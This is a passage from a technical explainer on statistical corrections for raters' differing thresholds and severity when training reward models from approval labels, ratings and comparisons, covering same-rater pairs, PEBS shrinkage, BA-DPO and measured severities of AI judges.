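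With good-or-bad labels, we can remove the threshold exactly, even if raters saw very different batches. Take two responses that the same rater judged separately, and keep the pair only if the rater approved one and rejected the other. With a = 1, and random errors that are independent between the two judgments,

P(approves only A) / P(approves only B) = e^(qA − t) / e^(qB − t) = e^(qA − qB)

The threshold t cancels, so the chance that A is the approved response is

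P(A | exactly one approval) = σ(qA − qB)

In the earlier two-rater example, A has q = 0.5 and B has q = 0:

| Rater | Approves only A | Approves only B | A's share of these cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (t = −1) | 22% | 13% | 0.62 |
| Strict (t = 1) | 28% | 17% | 0.62 |

Statisticians call this a conditional likelihood, because it uses the probability of the labels given that exactly one is an approval. The result is the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model for pairwise comparisons. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) credits the psychometrician David Andrich with deriving it this way from the Rasch model in 1978.

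Same-rater pairs can therefore be used directly in existing training software. As Liu and colleagues explain, developers usually fit reward models to comparisons by maximising log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)), which has the same form. Lian and colleagues already turned pass/fail labels into pairs, but they combined labels from different raters. Under the lopsided assignment in the two-rater example, that rule put B above A in 82% of pairs. Using only same-rater pairs would put A above B in 62%, but it requires raters who have judged both.

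The two responses don't have to answer the same prompt, so the method could use a regular chatbot user's clicks even if nobody else saw those responses. It also cancels some effects of selective clicking. If unhappy users are three times as likely to click as happy ones, every pair with one thumbs-up and one thumbs-down includes that factor of three once, whichever response got the thumbs-up, so the factor cancels. The effect doesn't cancel if some responses prompt more clicks than others, as with the hearts that Meta's users gave when saying goodbye.

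Most raters judge more than two responses. For a rater who approved k of them, the full conditional likelihood is

P(this set approved | k approvals) = e^(sum of q over this set) / Σ e^(sum of q over each possible set of k)

The threshold cancels here too, but in *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model*, Yang and Ma (2024) note that this calculation has numerical problems when raters have judged different items. They instead split each rater's items into random pairs, discard pairs with equal verdicts, and fit the Bradley–Terry model to the rest. Each label appears in at most one pair. If a rater approved A and rejected B and C, using both A–B and A–C would count the approval of A twice, so the two results would not be independent.

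Random pairing wastes some information because it uses only one of the possible ways to pair the labels. To recover it, Yang and Ma repeat the procedure with new random pairs and average the estimates. In simulations with 10,000 raters and 50 items, with each rater judging about five, the average eventually matched and then slightly beat a method that used every possible pair at once.

### What the pairs leave out

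In the two-rater example, discarding equal verdicts loses little information about which response is better, although it removes 65% of the lenient rater's pairs and 56% of the strict rater's. Even if we knew both thresholds exactly, using all the labels would give only 2% to 3% more statistical information about the gap between A and B. The loss grows when the responses are further apart. For a gap of 2 units with the threshold halfway between them, using all the labels would give 54% more information, though so large a gap is also easier to detect.

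The greater loss is the zero point, the level that separates good responses from bad ones. Two approvals from the same rater suggest that both responses are good, and two rejections suggest that both are bad. Without these pairs, the labels can only rank responses.

Raters who approve everything or reject everything contribute no pairs, because each pair needs one approved and one rejected response from the same rater. Someone who approves 90% of responses and has labelled five has a 59% chance of having approved all five. Raters with more evenly mixed verdicts also have more influence. With ten labels each, a rater who approved five can supply 25 different pairs, while one who approved nine can supply nine. This does not bias the result if all raters have the same idea of quality, but if very lenient raters also have different tastes, the reward model will mostly learn the tastes of the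 others.

The pairs also still depend on each rater's discrimination. For a rater with discrimination a, the chance that A is the approved response is σ(a(qA − qB)). In the two-rater example, that is 0.82 for a careful rater with a = 3 and 0.53 for a careless one with a = 0.25. Both rank A first, but mixing such raters can still put responses in the wrong order. Suppose the careful rater judges A and B, while the careless one judges B and a third response, C, with q = 1. An analyst who assumed that a = 1 for everyone would estimate that A is 1.5 units better than B and C only 0.25 units better than B, and would therefore rank A above C, although C is the best of the three.

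Only the part of a rater's threshold shared by both judgments cancels. If the threshold is t_A when judging A and t_B when judging B, the formula becomes σ(qA − qB − (t_A − t_B)). A rater who is half a unit stricter when judging A would approve A in only 50% of the pairs instead of 62%. The threshold could change because of fatigue, the topic, or getting used to a better model. Pairing labels that a rater gave close together in time and on similar topics would reduce the difference between t_A and t_B.

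Finally, the compared pairs have to link all the responses together. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs*, proved an error bound that depends on how well the comparisons link the items. They tested the effect of these links by resampling human votes on 30 language models from the comparison site LMArena. One design added votes mainly within groups of three models, and the other spread them across random pairs. Both designs ended with 1,650 votes, but the random pairs gave more accurate scores. Their connectivity measure was 95, compared with 8 for the grouped design, which makes the error bound about 3.5 times smaller. Similarly, if some users rate only cooking answers and others only coding answers, a reward model can compare the two kinds only by assuming that the same features make an answer good in both.

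### Asking for comparisons instead

Developers who want comparisons could ask raters for them directly. *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this for AI judges because absolute scores are subjective and judges use the scale inconsistently. Ten responses make 45 possible pairs and twenty make 190, and showing each pair in both orders doubles the number of judgments.

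Comparing two responses directly cancels the rater's threshold, but people may apply different standards when they see two responses together. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had crowd workers rate single responses from 1 to 7 and had other workers compare the same responses in pairs. They then checked whether the higher-rated response also won the comparison. The two methods disagreed in 59% of 500 pairs.

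That figure overstates the conflict, because it includes pairs where one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The methods picked opposite winners in 14% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs where both picked a winner. Noise probably explains much of this disagreement. Different groups of 13 workers did the two tasks, and even within the comparison task, one worker's choice matched the verdict of three others only 63% of the time, counting some ties as half a match. The pairs the methods disagreed on also tended to be closer in quality.

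Some of the disagreement may reflect a real change in standards. In one example, workers who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated them separately marked the denser one down for not following the instructions. Bansal and colleagues also collected 1-to-7 ratings for two responses shown together, and these disagreed with the separate ratings in 58% of pairs. Showing the responses together may therefore matter more than asking for a choice instead of a score.

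The choice of method also affected which trained model looked better. The team trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from a 7-billion-parameter model. Human evaluators then judged the selected responses against those of an older OpenAI model. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to the win rate.

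| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compared responses | Gain when people rated them separately |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |

The reward model trained on comparisons did clearly better when people compared responses, but the two models did about equally well when people rated them. A developer who trains and tests only with comparisons could therefore overestimate how much better each response will seem to a user who reads it alone. Superficial changes to a response may also affect comparisons more than ratings, as Tripathi and colleagues found with AI judges.

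### Ratings from raters with unknown scales

Wang and Shah proved that raters' scores can be useful beyond the order in which each rater puts the items, even if we know nothing about how raters use the scale. Researchers had often assumed otherwise. In the paper's simplest case, two raters each score one of two items, assigned by a coin toss. Each rater can use any scale that would always give a better item a higher score. Because each rater gives only one score, any method that uses only rankings has to guess which item is better and is right half the time.

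Their method usually picks the item with the higher score, but it does so at random, with a probability that rises with the gap between the scores:

P(choose the higher score) = ½(1 + w(gap)), for example with w(gap) = gap / (1 + gap)

Suppose the better item is worth 0.8 and the worse one 0.3. A strict rater reports these values unchanged, and a lenient rater adds 1 to each.

| Who rates the better item | Its score | The worse item's score | Chance of choosing the better item |
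|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 0.8 | 1.3 | 33% |
| Lenient rater | 1.8 | 0.3 | 80% |

The two assignments are equally likely, so the method is right 57% of the time. Always choosing the higher score would be right only 50% of the time, because it would always select the lenient rater's item.

The proof depends on adding the two possible gaps, each measured as the better item's score minus the worse item's. With f₁ and f₂ for the raters' scales and x₁ > x₂ for the items' values, the sum is

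[f₁(x₁) − f₂(x₂)] + [f₂(x₁) − f₁(x₂)] = [f₁(x₁) − f₁(x₂)] + [f₂(x₁) − f₂(x₂)]

Both brackets on the right are positive, because each rater would score the better item higher. So if one assignment produces a misleading gap, the other must produce a larger gap in the right direction. The method relies more on large gaps, so it is right more than half the time.

The randomness is necessary because, as Wang and Shah showed, any rule without it does no better than guessing for some scales. They also showed that comparing average or median scores isn't guaranteed to beat guessing, however many raters there are.

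Because the method protects against unknown scales, it is less accurate than comparing scores directly when raters are well calibrated. In a simulation where both raters reported the true values, always choosing the higher score would have been right every time, but the method cut the error rate only from 50% to about 38%. When one rater added 1 to every score, the method cut the error rate to about 45%.

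The theorem is less useful for good-or-bad labels, because two labels that differ always differ by the same amount. Random assignment alone helps with these labels. In the two-rater example, we can toss a coin to decide who judges which response, then choose the response labeled good, or guess if the labels match. This picks the better response 55% of the time, compared with 32% if the strict rater always judges A.

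### Matching whole distributions

Standardising gives every rater the same average and spread, but raters can also differ in the shape of their score distributions. Raban (2024), in *How should we aggregate ratings?*, describes one person who scores most films between 3 and 7 and another who gives half of all films a 9 and the rest a 10. A 9 from the first person puts a film above nearly all others, while a 9 from the second puts it in the bottom half.

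Raban's method replaces each score with its position among that rater's own scores, then finds the score at the same position for every rater and averages them. For a score r from rater k, where n is the number of raters,

converted score = (1/n) Σ F_j⁻¹(F_k(r))

F_k(r) is the share of rater k's scores that are no higher than r, and F_j⁻¹ gives rater j's score at that position. The method averages the converted scores for each item, then rescales the averages to the common distribution without changing their order.

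If every rater has scored every item and all agree on the order, this gives exactly the same result as a plain average. It matters when raters disagree and some use more of the scale than others:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Rater 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Rater 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Plain average | 4.3 | 6.7 |
| Average after conversion | 6.1 | 4.9 |

The plain average favours B because Rater 3 uses extreme scores. After conversion, each rater has equal influence and A wins by two to one. This is an improvement if Rater 3 habitually gives extreme scores. But if Rater 3 found A seriously harmful and the others had only a slight preference, the conversion has removed important information.

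A response's position also depends on what else the rater saw, so a mediocre response can rank near the top of a poor batch. Subtracting the average has the same problem. With good-or-bad labels, the formula makes a rejection count for more if it comes from a lenient rater, but it gives every approval the same value.

### When each correction is valid

| Correction | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Subtracting the average | Each rater has many scores, and batches have about the same average quality |
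| Standardising | The same, and batches also have a similar spread of quality |
| Same-rater pairs | The rater has given both verdicts, with the same threshold for both responses, and raters have similar discrimination |
| Direct comparisons | Raters value the same things in a pair as users do in a single response |
| Wang and Shah's method | Chance decides who rates what, and the scale has many levels |
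| Matching distributions | Batches have similar distributions of quality, the scale has many levels, and extreme scores are a habit and not a stronger opinion |

Same-rater pairs are the most promising of these corrections for thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, because the developer doesn't need to control which responses each person rates. But the pairs can only include clicks from people who have pressed both buttons.

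## Corrections that estimate each rater's scale

A developer can also use labels from people who have rated every response good or every response bad, by estimating each rater's threshold instead of cancelling it out. This requires assumptions about how thresholds vary, and the correction is only as accurate as the estimates.

### A reward model with a term for each rater

The simplest version adds one number per rater to an ordinary reward model:

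P(good | rater j) = σ(r(x, y) − t_j)

Training fits the reward r and the thresholds t_j together, using binary cross-entropy. If a rater rejects a response that the model predicted they would approve, training slightly lowers the reward for that response and raises that rater's threshold. At the best fit, the predicted number of approvals from each rater equals the actual number. The developer then drops the thresholds and trains the policy on r alone.

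In the two-rater example, where the strict rater saw only A and the lenient rater saw only B, pooled training gave A a reward of −0.5 and B a reward of 1. If the model has learned from other responses that the strict rater's threshold is 1 and the lenient rater's is −1, it adds each threshold to the matching reward and gets the true qualities, 0.5 for A and 0 for B.

A reward model gives similar scores to similar texts, so the thresholds of two people who have rated pancake recipes can be compared even if they never saw the same recipe. This doesn't work when a group of raters has judged only one kind of response, because a lower reward for that kind and higher thresholds for those raters fit the labels equally well.

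When a rater approves everything, the best-fitting threshold is minus infinity, even if the rater has given only three labels. To prevent this, developers can add a penalty for thresholds far from the average, which is a form of shrinkage.

### How much to trust a rater's own labels

Shrinkage combines a rater's own estimate with the group average. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

weight = τ² / (τ² + V)

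where τ² is the variance of the true values between raters and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. In Raj's PRISM estimates, τ² is 115.7 and individual scores scatter by 23.5 points, so an offset estimated from five scores has a sampling variance of about 23.5² / 5 = 110 and a weight of 115.7 / (115.7 + 110) = 0.51. If a participant's five scores average 20 points below the pooled prediction, we should lower our predictions for that person by about 10 points. After 45 scores, we should lower them by about 18.

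The same calculation for thresholds uses the spread of 0.74 implied by the PRISM scores. It assumes that a = 1, that the quality of each response is known, and that every response lies at the rater's threshold, where labels are most informative.

| Ratings from one person | Weight with PRISM scores | Weight with good-or-bad labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 45 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

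Good-or-bad labels lose more of their value when a rater nearly always gives the same verdict. If the rater approves 95% of responses, 45 labels justify a weight of only about 0.54.

Sampling noise makes the raters' estimated offsets vary more than their true offsets, so Raj estimates τ², the variance of the true offsets, by subtracting the average sampling variance from the variance of the estimates. If the result is negative, Raj sets τ² to zero and gives every rater the group average.

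Shrinkage doesn't solve the problem of raters who have judged only one kind of response. Suppose 1,000 raters have judged only responses in a new style and are all one unit stricter than other raters. To fit their labels with thresholds, the model would have to move 1,000 thresholds away from the average, and shrinkage penalizes each move. Lowering the reward for the new style also fits the labels, with almost no penalty, so the model underestimates that reward.

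### PEBS and the PRISM scores

Raj's method, PEBS, applies shrinkage to a reward model that has already been trained. For each rater, it fits

score = b_j + s_j · r(x, y) + noise

where b_j is the rater's offset and s_j is the slope, then shrinks both towards the group's values. Nothing in the reward model changes. Raj tested four ways of predicting scores that PRISM participants had given but the calibration had not used:

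| Calibration | Typical error (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One offset and slope for everyone | 25.52 |
| Each rater's own, without shrinkage | 23.73 |
| Each rater's own, with shrinkage (PEBS) | 23.33 |

PEBS reduced the error by 8.58% compared with a single calibration for everyone. Most of this improvement came from calibrating each rater separately, which reduced the error by 7.02% even without shrinkage. Shrunken offsets alone reduced it by 7.46%, far more than slopes alone (0.74%), and adding slopes to offsets contributed about one percentage point. On the PluriHarms harm ratings, however, correcting only the offsets or only the slopes made predictions worse, while correcting both improved them by 9.66%.

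The gain from offsets appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that they carried no information about the responses. Offsets can produce that gain just by accounting for the fact that some people give higher scores than others. This helps predict what number a person will choose, but it doesn't mean the system has become better at recognising good responses.

The improvement is fairly small because most of the error comes from noise and from disagreements that a constant can't describe. For a participant with 45 scores, correcting the offsets should lower the average squared error by τ² times the weight, or 115.7 × 0.90 = 105. The pooled squared error is 25.52² = 651, so the typical error should fall by about 8%. Knowing everyone's offset perfectly would raise the reduction only to about 9%. Raj's full formula, which includes slopes and the number of scores from each rater,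 predicted 8.43%.

PEBS began to beat the pooled calibration at five ratings per rater, while calibrations without shrinkage needed 20 to match it. With about three ratings, PEBS did worse than pooling. Correctly weighted shrinkage should never do worse than pooling on average, so the problem is probably in estimating the weights or in fitting a slope to three points.

Predictions improved for 71.9% of raters and got worse for 28.1%. Raj warns that shrinkage moves estimates most strongly toward the average for people who have given few ratings. If those people come disproportionately from under-represented groups, the method will understate how much these groups differ from the average. Raj recommends checking for this when unusual raters matter to a decision.

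None of Raj's tests used good-or-bad labels. They don't show whether approvals and rejections give enough information to estimate a threshold in practice.

### Why the same response still wins

If s_j is positive, b_j + s_j · r increases with r, so calibration doesn't change which of two responses scores higher. One of the 1,394 PRISM participants got a slightly negative slope, but this didn't affect the measured accuracy. The reward model picked the preferred response in 68.34% of pairs with either the pooled calibration or PEBS. Best-of-N sampling would also choose the same response.

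Training the thresholds jointly with the reward model can change which response scores highest, because the thresholds affect what r learns. PEBS takes r as given, so if pooled training has led r to score a style too low because strict raters judged it, calibration will not correct that error.

Yet Raj also reports gains for policies. In a reinforcement learning experiment on PRISM, the policy trained with uncorrected rewards collapsed at a KL divergence of 1.0 or more from its starting model, while the policy trained with PEBS did not collapse and scored 2.16 points higher with a judge model. In theory, an offset shared by every response to a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged, and a slope s_j has the same effect as dividing the KL penalty weight β by s_j. A single calibration can therefore change how far the policy moves from its starting model, but not in which direction.

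Two explanations for the gain remain plausible. Reinforcement learning can be sensitive to reward size, so the rescaling may have kept training stable. Or, if each prompt used its own rater's slope, the policy may have changed more on some prompts than on others. Multiplying all the uncorrected rewards by one well-chosen constant would test whether the raters' individual slopes were necessary.

In another experiment, Raj relabeled preference pairs using the corrected rewards and trained new policies on them with DPO. Accuracy on pairs from people whose data wasn't used in training rose by 8.81 percentage points for Llama-3-8B in a single run, and by an average of 12.90 points for Mistral 7B over seven runs. Raj notes that the rule about increasing maps doesn't apply to the new policies, because the training data have changed.

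But the rule does apply to the relabelling. If both responses in a pair go through the same rater's calibration, the corrected reward ranks the same response higher as the uncorrected one does. The improvement could then come from replacing inconsistent human labels with the reward model's more consistent ones, which wouldn't require PEBS. Training another policy on pairs relabelled with the uncorrected reward would show how much the calibration added. PEBS also has no personal estimates for people who aren't in its data.

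Raj also found that the average loss on held-out comparisons improved by 5.7%. This loss depends on the size of the gap between two rewards as well as on which is higher. The median change was close to zero, and a minority of participants accounted for the gain. Raj describes these participants as having unusual offsets, but the slopes must have produced the gain, because an offset cancels when we subtract one of a rater's scores from another.

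### Where PEBS failed

Raj also tested whether the method works with reward models built on other language models. These tests used HelpSteer2, a data set that does not identify its annotators, so Raj treated the five qualities they scored (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) as "pseudo-raters". The table shows how much PEBS reduced the error in predicting coherence.

| Base model | Trained to score coherence | Trained to score verbosity |
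|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium-14B | 42% | 43% |
| Mistral-Small-22B | 20% | 42% |
| Llama-3-8B | −171% | 43% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | −110% | 43% |

The error for Llama-3-8B rose to 2.7 times its previous size. In both failures, the reward model gave nearly the same coherence score to everything, which leaves little information for fitting a slope. Raj does not claim that this caused the failures.

These results are a reason to check the spread of a reward model's scores before calibrating them. They are weaker evidence about differences between people, because coherence and verbosity are different qualities rather than two people's opinions of one quality. On the real raters in PRISM and PluriHarms, the method improved predictions with all three reward models Raj tried, including one based on a smaller Llama model.

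PEBS also brought little improvement on MultiPref, in which people expressed preferences on a five-point scale. Raj's formula predicted an 18% improvement, but the measured one was 0.5%. The formula assumes that each rater's ratings vary continuously and are normally distributed around the rater's average, which poorly describes five ordered categories. Raj suggests replacing the normal distribution for such data. Good-or-bad labels have only two categories, so they would also need a different model, such as the threshold model with a penalty on each t_j.

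### Training on scores corrected for severity

Another approach is to correct the ratings first and train a network on the result. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) did this for hate speech in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*. About 10,000 workers on Mechanical Turk answered ten questions about each comment they read, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence. The full set contained 50,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, with about four raters per comment.

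Kennedy and colleagues assigned comments so that a chain of at most six links connected any two raters or comments. Sachdeva and Boudol, who later reused the data, describe a reference set of 70 comments, each with more than 200 annotations. With this design, Kennedy's team estimated each rater's severity with a reliability of 0.94, where 1 would mean no measurement error. The team also removed raters who gave low-quality answers.

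The resulting hate speech scores ran from about −8 to 5. The team trained some networks to predict a comment's score directly from its text. Other networks predicted how a rater would answer each of the ten questions, with the rater's estimated severity as an extra input. A Rasch model then converted the predicted answers into a score.

Using severity as an input is more flexible than subtracting t_j because the network can learn that strict and lenient raters disagree about crude jokes but not about calls for genocide. To score a new response, a developer could set the severity input to the average across raters. Estimating severity beforehand also prevents the network from changing the thresholds to make up for its own mistakes, although errors in the estimates carry over into training.

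Kennedy and colleagues report that their model predicts significantly better than Google's Perspective classifier. This comparison doesn't measure the benefit of correcting for severity, because Perspective predicts a different target, toxicity, and was trained on different data. A fair test would train the same network on corrected and uncorrected scores.

Research on automatic essay scoring comes closer to such a test. When researchers changed which rater's score they used for each essay, the predictions of networks trained on corrected scores changed less than those of networks trained on raw scores. This is what we would expect if the raw-score networks had been learning the raters' habits, but it doesn't show that the corrected-score networks were more accurate. *Neural Networks or Linguistic Features?* later used the same approach but corrected only for severity, to keep the model simple.

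Severity may not be the main problem with a rater's scores. *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring* describes 1,805 school essays, each scored by about four of 38 untrained Mechanical Turk workers. The workers' scores correlated with the official scores, with coefficients from 0.37 to 0.81. Correcting for severity by subtracting a constant from a worker's scores doesn't change how well they correlate with the official scores, so it can't help with the worker at 0.37.

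*A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability* (Zupanc and Štrumbelj, 2018) studied large-scale essay marking over five years and estimated that raters typically moved an essay's grade by 2 points on a 50-point scale. One essay in ten received a score at least 5 points away from its actual quality. Most of this error came from raters' inconsistency rather than bias, so correcting for severity would remove only the smaller part of it.

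Training can also leave little difference in severity to correct. According to *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), the average scores of two trained human raters differed by only 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range in each of the essay sets it examined. The spread of offsets in PRISM, whose participants were untrained, was about ten times as large. *LLM Judges as Raters* also found that the severity of AI judges depended on how good the essay was, which a single offset per rater can't represent.

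### Models of what each person wants

Multi-annotator networks go further and give each rater their own output. All the raters share the part of the network that reads the text and turns it into a list of numbers φ(x, y), called features. Each rater then has their own weights w_j:

P(good | rater j) = σ(w_j · φ(x, y) − t_j)

If every rater has the same weights, this is the reward model with a term for each rater. If one rater's weights are a multiple of another's, the two raters differ in discrimination. If the weights point in different directions, the raters have different ideas of quality, for example because one rewards detail and the other brevity.

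The extra flexibility requires more data. A language model may have several thousand features, while PRISM participants gave about 45 scores each. To compensate, developers can shrink each person's weights towards the average or assign people to a small number of groups. Raj compared PEBS with P-GenRM, a personalised reward model from 2026 that uses learned user prototypes. With whole conversations held out, P-GenRM reduced the error on PRISM by 8.13%, compared with 5.88% for PEBS. P-GenRM needs more computation to score a response, but its larger reduction suggests that an offset and slope miss part of how people differ.

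Better personalised reward models do not necessarily produce better personalised chatbots. Raj cites a 2025 study in which the accuracy of reward models had a rank correlation of only 0.08 to 0.31 with the accuracy of the resulting policies. The best reward model on Personalized RewardBench, a 2026 benchmark, reached only 75.9% accuracy on individual users' preferences.

A developer who wants one chatbot for everyone can average the raters' rewards. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, showed that this average can't in general be recovered from anonymous comparisons. In one of their examples, one third of users strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones:

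| Users | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but they win 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative. DPO trained on the pooled comparisons would therefore favour them. This problem doesn't arise when raters differ only in their thresholds, which cancel in comparisons.

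Knowing a little about who gave each label can help. Shirali and colleagues derived an approximate correction to DPO that needs only a second comparison by the same person for each one in the data. An exact method exists if every type of user judges every pair, but it can learn only from pairs on which all the types agree. If three types chose almost at random between similar responses, it would discard about three quarters of the pairs. Shirali and colleagues proved that no exact method of this kind can use the pairs on which types disagree. Separate reward models avoid this limitation but take more compute to train and more space to store.

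*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) presents a method that doesn't require knowing who gave each label. It trains the reward model to predict only which response wins, not how often. The ranking then matches the population's average preferences if individual differences are symmetric around the average. In simulations of users modelled on real people, the method reduced disagreement with the true average preferences from 12% to 8%. The paper reports that it also compared well with methods that track each user.

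If the assumption of symmetry fails, the method can choose the response that is worse on average. Suppose 70% of users value response A one unit more than response B, and 30% value it three units less. A is worse on average, by 0.2 units, but wins about 53% of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues use an example like this to show how standard training goes wrong, but their method would also choose A. The method also assumes that a random user judges each pair. For good-or-bad labels, the same idea would favor whatever most raters approve, as KTO already does with equal weights, so it wouldn't help if strict and lenient raters judged different kinds of response.

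### A bias that every rater shares

Correcting each rater relative to the group leaves the group's own bias in place. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, worked out the consequences for pairwise comparisons. Their method lets a developer name an attribute of responses, such as being long, and gives each rater a term for how much they favour it:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + θ_k(g_A − g_B))

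where g is 1 for a response with the attribute and 0 for one without it. A rater's general threshold has already cancelled, but θ_k remains because it affects only one of the two responses. We can think of a rater with a positive θ_k as having a lower threshold for long responses than for short ones.

Ferrara and colleagues split θ_k into the average across raters and each rater's deviation from it. The comparisons determine the deviations, provided a chain of comparisons involving the attribute connects the raters. They don't determine the average, because if every θ_k fell by one unit and the reward for long responses rose by one unit, the predicted choices would stay the same. The data therefore can't show whether long responses are better or all the raters are biased towards them.

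The policy can learn a shared preference for length because that preference depends only on the response. It can't represent one rater's deviation from the shared preference, because the deviation depends on who is judging, and the policy's input doesn't include that. However, if the text of a particular kind of response indicates which raters judged it, their average deviation can still affect the reward, as rater severity can when good-or-bad labels are pooled. Randomly assigning comparisons to raters prevents this.

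In BA-DPO, the rater's term changes how much each comparison affects the policy. At the start of training, ordinary DPO gives every comparison a weight of 0.5. If a rater with θ_k = 1 prefers the longer response, BA-DPO reduces the weight to 0.27, because the rater's bias partly explains the choice. If the same rater prefers the shorter response, BA-DPO raises the weight to 0.73.

The team tested this on responses signed with first names that suggested a man or a woman, and a white or a black person. Sixty simulated raters voted on pairs of responses, with a known average bias towards women's names and names associated with black people. The team reported how often a 0.5-billion-parameter model's responses would carry each kind of name.

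| Model | Woman's name | Name associated with black people |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 52% |
| DPO | 96% | 99% |
| BA-DPO, one shared term per attribute | 55% | 61% |
| BA-DPO, shared and individual terms | 54% | 60% |

Across this model and an 8-billion-parameter one, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift that DPO had caused. Individual terms closely matched the raters' true biases (correlations of 0.95 and 0.98) but made almost no difference to the policy, as the theory predicts. Methods designed for disagreement between raters did worse. Group-DRO, which gives more weight to groups that the policy serves badly, removed only 4% to 18% of the shift because all or most of the raters shared the biases.

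Ferrara and colleagues also used real comparisons from 227 MultiPref annotators, who tended to favour longer responses. DPO made the 0.5-billion-parameter model's answers 96 tokens longer on average, and BA-DPO removed about half of this increase. Longer answers are sometimes better, so the right amount to remove is unknown. The team also measured how accurately the policy's implied reward predicted annotators' choices. Under DPO, accuracy was about 13 percentage points higher when the responses differed in length than when they didn't, compared with a gap of 2 points or less under BA-DPO.

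Since the comparisons can't determine the average bias, the developer has to supply it. By default, BA-DPO keeps the attribute about as common as it was in the starting model, so it also keeps any bias that model already had. The developer can instead choose a target, and the choice can have a large effect. With β = 0.5, moving one unit from the shared bias into the reward multiplies the policy's odds of using the attribute by e² ≈ 7.4. Attributes that the developer doesn't name remain uncorrected.

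The same limit applies to good-or-bad labels. If every rater is one unit stricter about a new model version's style, the thresholds t_j can't correct for the shift, because each rater has only one threshold for all styles. Adding a term for the style would make it possible to estimate how the raters differ in strictness about it, but not how strict they are on average.

Ferrara and colleagues also found that when each rater had a separate term and there was no shared term, the average bias was learned 60 times more slowly with 60 raters, because each judgment updated only one rater's term. The thresholds in a jointly trained reward model could be similarly slow to learn, since every label changes the reward but only rater j's labels change t_j. Low labels from severe raters might then lower the reward before the thresholds have adjusted. A developer could use a higher learning rate for the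 thresholds or estimate them beforehand, as Kennedy and colleagues did.

### What each method needs and improves

| Method | Data needed | What can improve | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model with a threshold per rater | Rater identities, and raters linked by shared or similar responses | Ranking, and through it behaviour | Derived from the threshold model |
| PEBS | Rater identities and at least five scores each | Calibration; the gains in behaviour may have other causes | Good for scores from real people, none for good-or-bad labels |
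| Severity-corrected training scores | Rater identities and a planned chain of shared items | Ranking and calibration | Large real data sets, but few comparisons with uncorrected training |
| Personalised reward models | Many ratings per person, or groups of similar people | Calibration and each person's ranking | Real ratings, but a weak link to behaviour |
| Sign estimator | Comparisons without identities | Ranking by average preference | Proof under symmetry, and simulated users |
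| BA-DPO | Comparisons and a named attribute; identities are optional | Behaviour | Strong for planted biases, moderate for real annotators |

The reward model with a shrunken threshold for each user suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks most directly, but it has the least experimental support. A developer could test it by training one reward model with these thresholds and one without, then comparing them on responses that a separate panel had judged under random assignment. Users would need stable identifiers, and Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating the identifiers and the estimated biases as personal data.

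## AI graders as raters with thresholds of their own

Developers now get many of their good-or-bad labels from language models instead of people. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of graders used in training, covers programs that compare a response with an answer key or run its code, and AI judges that score a response against written criteria. An AI judge has a threshold t like any other rater, so a developer who swaps one judge for another may change the standard without meaning to. These graders are easier to study than people in one way, because every grader can judge every response, which provides complete linking at little cost.

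### Nine models on a human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol measured the thresholds of nine language models using the hate speech data that Kennedy and colleagues collected. Each language model answered the data set's ten questions about the 70 reference comments in the data. Sachdeva and Boudol then fitted a many-facet Rasch model to the answers, with the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties fixed at the values estimated from human raters.

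"Severity" in this study means a high threshold for calling a comment hateful. A rater with low severity flags comments readily, so we would call it strict if its task were to mark comments as acceptable instead.

All nine models had lower severity than the median human. The last column converts each severity into the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers, relative to a rater with a severity of 0.

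| Model | Severity | Relative odds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 | 1.3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 | 1.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 | 1.7 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 | 2.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.27 | 3.6 |

These values depend on the prompt. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, putting the one about genocide first, most models became less likely to flag. The change was statistically significant for four models, lowering their odds of choosing the more hateful answer by factors of 1.31 (MiniMax M2.5) to 1.84 (GPT-OSS 120B). A factor of 1.84 is 0.61 on the severity scale, enough to move GPT-OSS 120B from the second most likely to flag to about where GPT-5.4 was under the original question order.

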